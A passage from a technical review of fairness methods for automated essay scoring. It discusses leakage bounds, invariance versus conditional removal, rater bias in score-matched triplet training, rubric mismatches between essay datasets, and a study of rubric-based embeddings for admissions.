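FairBatch changes how often training uses examples from each group. Gate gives the classifier the group label but trains it on balanced data, so the label doesn't work as a shortcut. Both were among the fairest methods, although neither reduced leakage. The contrastive losses removed the most group information, but on the biographies they left a slightly larger gap than ordinary training.

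Shen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.072 and −0.222 between the fairness of the embeddings and the fairness of the predictions. These figures are less precise than they look, because they come from 20,000 random points per set of methods, drawn from curves fitted to five training runs of each method. The correlations also include methods designed to work without reducing the group information in the embeddings, so they do not show that reducing it is useless within a single method.

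Leakage does limit how unfair a scorer can be. Take equal numbers of native and ESL essays with the same human score s, and let p be the accuracy of the best possible group probe on them. If a scorer computes pass or fail from the embedding alone, then

$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{native},s)-\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{ESL},s)\bigr| \le 2p-1$$

This is because the pass decision can serve as a probe. If native writers pass more often, someone who guesses "native" for every pass and "ESL" for every fail is right with probability (1 + gap)/2, which cannot be more than p, the best possible accuracy. If p is 54 percent, the pass rates can differ by at most 8 percentage points. If p is 90 percent, they could differ by up to 80 points, or not at all.

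Low leakage at equal quality therefore guarantees nearly equal treatment. But most of the methods in the table leak so much that almost any gap in scores is possible, which helps to explain the weak correlations.

With contrastive losses, the gap on the tweets is larger than the 8.4 points this limit would allow at a probe accuracy of 54.2 percent. That does not necessarily break the limit, which applies to tweets with the same sentiment, because Shen and colleagues' probe covered happy and sad tweets together. They also caution that their probes may not be the best possible.

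### Overall removal can make errors less equal

Removing group information overall can increase unfairness if the groups differ in quality. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove that an embedding with no group information overall leads to equal average decisions, whereas one with no group information among people with the same true label leads to equal error rates. They tested both kinds of removal on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. These are the results for a Dutch dataset from which they had removed half of the positive cases in the group where positives were already rarer:

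| | Ordinary training | Removed overall | Removed at equal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for group, overall | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| AUC for group, at equal label | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Gap in positive decisions | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| AUC for the true label | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Removing group information made the groups look alike across all examples, but among examples with the same label, they became slightly easier to tell apart and their error rates became much less equal. The same would happen with essays if good ones were more common in one group. The encoder would have to misrepresent some essays' quality, so it would treat equally good essays differently depending on the writer's group.

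The result varied across datasets. On the two X-ray tasks, overall removal also narrowed the gap in error rates. On one tabular dataset, removal at equal labels widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28, possibly because one subgroup had fewer than 80 rows. None of the datasets contained text, but the proof does not depend on the type of data. It supports the aim of matching essays by score but does not show that a triplet loss achieves it.

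### Equal scores without erasing the group

FairBatch and Gate show that a developer can make decisions more equal while leaving the group fully readable. Shan and Mueller (2025) report a similar result for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They asked the model to assign a gender or race to names, where this knowledge is legitimate, and to professions, where it reflects stereotypes. Switching off selected internal features reduced the gender skew across professions by 6.1 percent and slightly improved the model's recognition of gender from names. For race, the skew fell by 34.2 percent and recognition of race from names fell by 2.1 percent. The stereotypes seem to depend partly on features the model does not need to recognise the group.

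These results come from word-association prompts, and the same technique increased bias by 75.5 percent in predicting the education a job requires. Gate also requires knowing every writer's group at the time of scoring, and an exam board may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it.

A debiasing method can narrow the gap between groups and still leave both groups worse off, whether or not it erases group information. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, tested four debiasing methods on biographies. Nullspace projection narrowed the gender gap from 15.7 to 12.1 points, but the share of people whose profession the classifier recognised fell from 80.6 to 78.9 percent for women and from 78.7 to 76.8 percent for men. A method that directly targets equal recognition rates narrowed the gap to 12.0 points,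 but recognition fell by about 7 points for both groups. Fan and Yun's January model also narrowed the high-score gap but gave strong writers in both groups lower scores. Zhu and colleagues propose counting debiasing as a success only if the gap shrinks and the group that was worse off before does no worse afterwards.

### Choosing an aim

Equal scoring is the natural aim for an exam board with one scorer and a fixed pass mark. Scores affect students, and the board can check the scores directly by comparing machine and human scores for each group. It doesn't need to retrain the encoder unless simpler corrections fail. But the check covers only that scorer, so the board must repeat it whenever it trains a new scoring head or starts testing a different population.

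Conditional removal is more useful when several scorers share an embedding. If equally good essays have the same distribution of embeddings in every group, any head that uses only the embedding will give them the same average score in every group, including heads built later. Parikh and colleagues show that this still holds when the share of good essays in each group changes, as long as essays of a given quality stay the same. The guarantee applies only to the kind of quality used for matching. If essays were matched on overall score, a new head that scores grammar alone could still produce a gap between groups.

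Unconditional removal guarantees equal average decisions across groups on any later task, regardless of differences in quality. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) pursues this goal for embeddings that many models will share. This approach could suit a supplier that does not know what its customers will predict and considers equal average outcomes fair in every use. It is unsuitable for grading when the groups' human scores differ.

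Privacy is the best reason for unconditional removal. Suppose a testing agency sends embeddings to a contractor but doesn't want the contractor to learn which writers are ESL. Equal scores would not prevent this. Conditional removal would only partly prevent it, because quality itself can reveal the group. The agency should test the embeddings with strong nonlinear probes on all the essays together. Even perfect removal would achieve little if the contractor also received the essays, since it could look for missing articles in the text.

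## What if the human scores used for matching are biased?

Score-matched triplets rely on the human score as an accurate measure of an essay's quality. If raters mark ESL writers too low, the triplets pair essays that are not equally good, and the encoder learns the raters' error.

Suppose raters mark every ESL essay 0.1 too low. An ESL essay that deserves 0.7 gets 0.6, so the matching rule pairs it with a native writer's essay that deserves 0.6. Suppose also that training succeeds completely and the scorer gives both essays the same score:

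| Essay | True quality | Human score | Machine score | Error against human score | Error against true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| ESL | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

The gap between the groups is zero when measured against the human scores, but 0.1 when measured against true quality. A scorer that correctly gave the ESL essay 0.7 would appear to favour ESL writers by 0.1 when measured against the human scores.

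If raters mark ESL essays too low by b, the true gap is the measured gap plus b. Fan and Yun measured a high-score gap of 0.062 after retraining. If b were 0.1, the true gap would be about 0.16. If the raters were 0.06 too lenient towards ESL writers, the true gap would be almost zero.

### How biased scores teach the encoder a deduction

Triplets built on biased scores can also create a bias that the encoder did not have. Suppose an encoder starts out recording only true quality, multiplied by some factor k, and ignores the writer's group. Consider this triplet:

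- **Anchor:** a native writer's essay that deserves 0.6 and gets 0.6.
- **Positive:** an ESL essay that deserves 0.7 and gets 0.6.
- **Negative:** an ESL essay that deserves 0.5 and gets 0.4.

The positive and the negative are both 0.1k from the anchor, so the loss equals the margin α however far the encoder stretches the quality axis. To lower it, the encoder has to treat the two groups differently. If it subtracts an amount c, up to 0.1, from the quality of every ESL essay, the distances become k(0.1 − c) and k(0.1 + c), and the loss is

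$$L = \max(0,\ \alpha - 2kc)$$

With k = 10 and a margin of 1, the loss reaches zero at c = 0.05, when the encoder has learned half of the raters' deduction. The scoring head, which developers also fit to the human scores, can learn the rest if the embedding reveals the group in some other way.

Biased scores can also cause a probe to miss group information. An embedding that records only the biased score passes the test for conditional removal, because it does not reveal the group among essays with the same human score. But among essays of the same true quality, it reveals the group perfectly, since every ESL essay's score is 0.1 lower. A scoring head cannot correct this unless it also receives the writer's group as input, because an ESL essay that deserves 0.7 and a native speaker's essay that deserves 0.6 have the same embedding.

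Whole-point scores make this bias more harmful. In ASAP 2.0, one point is 0.2 on the rescaled range, so an average deduction of 0.1 could mean that half of the ESL essays lose a full point. An ESL essay that deserves a 4 but gets a 3 can then serve as the negative for a native speaker's essay that got a 4, and training pushes the embeddings of two equally good essays apart.

### What is known about the raters

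Neither essay collection can show whether its raters underscored ESL writers. ELLIPSE has no native English writers for comparison. ASAP 2.0 has both groups, but a lower average for ESL writers could come from weaker essays, stricter marking or both.

The ELLIPSE raters were better prepared than most. According to Crossley and colleagues, all 26 had taught English as a second language and spent about 50 minutes on an online course about implicit bias. They scored randomly assigned essays without information about the writers. Even so, a statistical model separated them into 13 levels of strictness, with 2.88 units between the strictest and the most lenient. A gap of that size means that if the strictest rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, the most lenient is about 18 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3. Random assignment keeps these differences from favouring particular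 kinds of writers within ELLIPSE, but we cannot tell from it whether the panel as a whole was stricter or more lenient than the people who scored ASAP 2.0.

Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, studied how raters' biases affect an automated scorer. They used 1,840 essays that Brazilian students wrote in Portuguese for a national exam. Each essay had one rater, who wrote a comment to justify the score. Fan and Yun cite this study as evidence that reweighting cannot correct disparities in biased data, but it did not test reweighting or include ESL writers.

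Amorim and colleagues looked for signs of bias in these comments. They measured how close each comment was to five lists of subjective expressions, such as words of sentiment or emphasis. They then grouped the essays by how far a model's score was from the rater's, and removed from the training data the essays whose comments were least typical of their group. They tested the result against ordinary exam scores and against 50 essays on which three experts, with instructions to be impartial and unlimited time, had given similar scores. These are the QWKs for the best of their five models:

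| Training essays removed | Ordinary scores | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

The other four models followed the same pattern. A developer who had only the ordinary scores would have concluded that the correction did harm.

Fifty essays are a small test set, and essays on which three experts agree are probably easier to score than most. The method also looks for comments that differ from the norm, so it would miss a prejudice that most raters share, such as a tendency to mark ESL writers down. That kind of prejudice would spoil score matching.

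The developer could test for bias more directly by asking raters to score only the argument of ESL essays, giving some raters the originals and others copies with corrected grammar. The arguments are the same in both versions, so consistently lower scores for the originals would be evidence of bias. The gap would also give an estimate of b, at least for the argument score. The developer could then add b to the ESL scores before matching, but this would correct only the average, not the scores of the particular essays that lost a point.

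### Do equal scores in the two collections mean equal quality?

Fan and Yun describe both collections as using holistic rubrics for argumentative writing, but this is true only of ASAP 2.0. According to *RubricWorld*, the ASAP 2.0 criteria are argument quality, use of evidence, organisation, language control and mechanics. ELLIPSE raters scored only command of English, so an essay in fluent English with a weak argument could get a 5 out of 5 in ELLIPSE and a 3 out of 6 in ASAP 2.0.

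All the ELLIPSE writers are ESL writers, so any difference in strictness between the ELLIPSE and ASAP 2.0 rubrics works like rater bias. If ELLIPSE scores are 0.1 lower for equally good writing, the encoder will learn the same deduction from cross-collection triplets as in the example above, and if they are 0.1 higher, it will learn to favour ESL writers.

How much this matters depends on how many pairs cross between the collections. With ELLIPSE's half-point steps, which Kucia and colleagues and *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) both confirm, these are the closest matches:

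| ASAP 2.0 score | Rescaled | Closest ELLIPSE score | Rescaled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the lowest and highest ASAP 2.0 scores are within 0.02 of an ELLIPSE score. About 8 percent of ASAP 2.0 essays have one of those two scores, so the other 92 percent would have no possible match in ELLIPSE.

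This changes how to interpret the match-radius ablation. Fan and Yun report that the high-score gap fell by 34.0 percent with a radius of 0.01, 39.9 percent with 0.02 and 23.3 percent with 0.05. They attribute the smaller reduction at 0.01 to a shortage of pairs, and the smaller reduction at 0.05 to noise from looser matching.

With the published score steps, however, radii of 0.01 and 0.02 allow exactly the same pairs, so the difference between their results would have to be chance. This is possible, because the gaps were 0.068 and 0.062, each averaged over three runs, and the difference is only about twice its standard error. Other differences of this size in the ablations would then be equally uninformative.

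A radius of 0.05 would allow matches with ELLIPSE at every ASAP 2.0 score. The matched scores would differ by at most a quarter of an ASAP point, which is small compared with ordinary disagreement between raters. The different rubrics would therefore explain the weaker result at 0.05 better than looser matching would.

But Fan and Yun may not have used these scores. They count 1,204 test essays above 0.75, 731 above 0.80 and 389 above 0.85. The only published score between 0.75 and 0.85 is a 5 in ASAP 2.0, which becomes 0.8, and a single score cannot account for both drops. Averaging ELLIPSE's six skill scores would produce other values in this range, but at least a quarter of the ELLIPSE test essays would then have to fall within one narrow band near the top of the scale, which is unlikely given the bell-shaped distribution that Crossley and colleagues describe. Without knowing how the scores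 were converted, we can't tell how many pairs combined essays from both collections.

The safest choice is to match only within ASAP 2.0. A developer who needs the ELLIPSE essays could have one panel score a sample from both collections on both rubrics, then use the results to convert one scale to the other. Matching essays by rank would not work, because it assumes that the English learners in ELLIPSE write as well on average as the students in ASAP 2.0.

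### An experiment with deliberately biased scores

The bias in real scores is rarely known, so Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) added a known bias to real scores in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, with CVs, transcripts, essays and recommendation letters. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. For training, they raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points each, with b between 0 and 2.5.

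Isley and colleagues proved how a model inherits such a bias when its size depends only on the group. For essays that raters mark 0.1 too low if the writer is ESL, their argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{human score}\mid h] = \mathbb{E}[\text{true quality}\mid h] - 0.1\,\Pr(\text{ESL}\mid h)$$

The left-hand side is what an accurate scorer learns to predict from the embedding h. If h makes it certain that the writer is ESL, the scorer deducts the full 0.1. If h puts the probability of ESL at one half, everyone with that embedding loses 0.05. An encoder that hid the writer's group among essays of equal true quality would therefore give some protection against biased raters, but matching on biased scores weakens that protection.

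In the admissions data, embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large predicted gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. Rewriting an application's names, pronouns and other gendered words from female to male raised the predicted probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average. Under this experiment's formula, a bias of b = 1 adds 2 × 1 × 0.91, or about 1.8 points, to the male version's advantage. When the model selected the top 20 percent of applicants, the share of women fell almost to zero at b = 2.5, and the average true score of those selected fell too.

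### Redaction, full independence and averaging

Redaction replaced names and gendered words with neutral ones before embedding, but a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.813 (0.812 in Isley and colleagues' earlier preprint). As with training on rewritten copies, a test that swaps gendered words will show no bias after redaction, even if the model gives women lower scores because of the remaining signs of gender.

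Isley and colleagues also argue against making the embedding fully independent of gender, because this would force equal admission rates even if one group were better qualified. They add that it might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

The earlier preprint rejected this approach on theoretical grounds alone. The current version tests a weaker form, which makes each feature uncorrelated with gender. This form selected applicants with lower true scores than the rubric method described below did, and it still showed a moderate bias in the swap test. The experiment only partly tests full independence, because removing correlations can leave nonlinear information about gender in place.

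A third approach scored a male and a female version of each application and averaged the results. This guarantees that swapping the applicant's gender doesn't change the score, but it selected fewer women than the rubric method, and the applicants it selected were weaker. Even without added bias, the original model had scored male versions 0.64 points lower than female ones. Isley and colleagues think the model used gender as a stand-in for qualifications that the embeddings recorded poorly. Averaging removed this advantage for women without adding the missing information about qualifications.

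### Features taken from a rubric

Their own proposal is to build a new embedding from criteria that experts consider relevant, instead of removing information from a general-purpose one. With the admissions staff, they defined 396 features, of which 335 came from transcripts, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. OpenAI's GPT-5 models extracted these features from each application. A model could predict gender from them with an AUC of only 0.617.

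Scorers trained on these rubric features showed almost no bias in the swap test and selected the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring groups at every level of added bias. They predicted the true scores more accurately than scorers trained on ordinary embeddings, but were less accurate on the biased scores. As with the Brazilian essays, checking accuracy against biased scores would have favoured the worse model.

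The comparison may favor the rubric, because its features came from the same scoring guide the admissions officers used. But Isley and colleagues also used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the true outcome, and models using the rubric features again selected stronger students than models using the embeddings. The main pattern also held with two other kinds of scoring model, a different embedding model, and a bias based on race.

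The rubric's most serious limit for grading is that biased scores can still distort the weight of a legitimate feature. When Isley and colleagues added a bonus for economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the swap test still found almost no bias. Yet the quality of the selected group fell as the bonus grew, eventually below that of the group selected with ordinary embeddings. The rubric also took a lot of time and expert knowledge to build, and the study covers only one programme. Its features exclude group membership even where it might be relevant, as in some medical predictions.

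Grammar could play the same role in essay scoring. It belongs in the rubric, but if raters penalize ESL writers' errors too heavily, a model trained on their scores will give grammar too much weight. An essay-scoring model would also lack the transcripts that supplied most of the admissions features.
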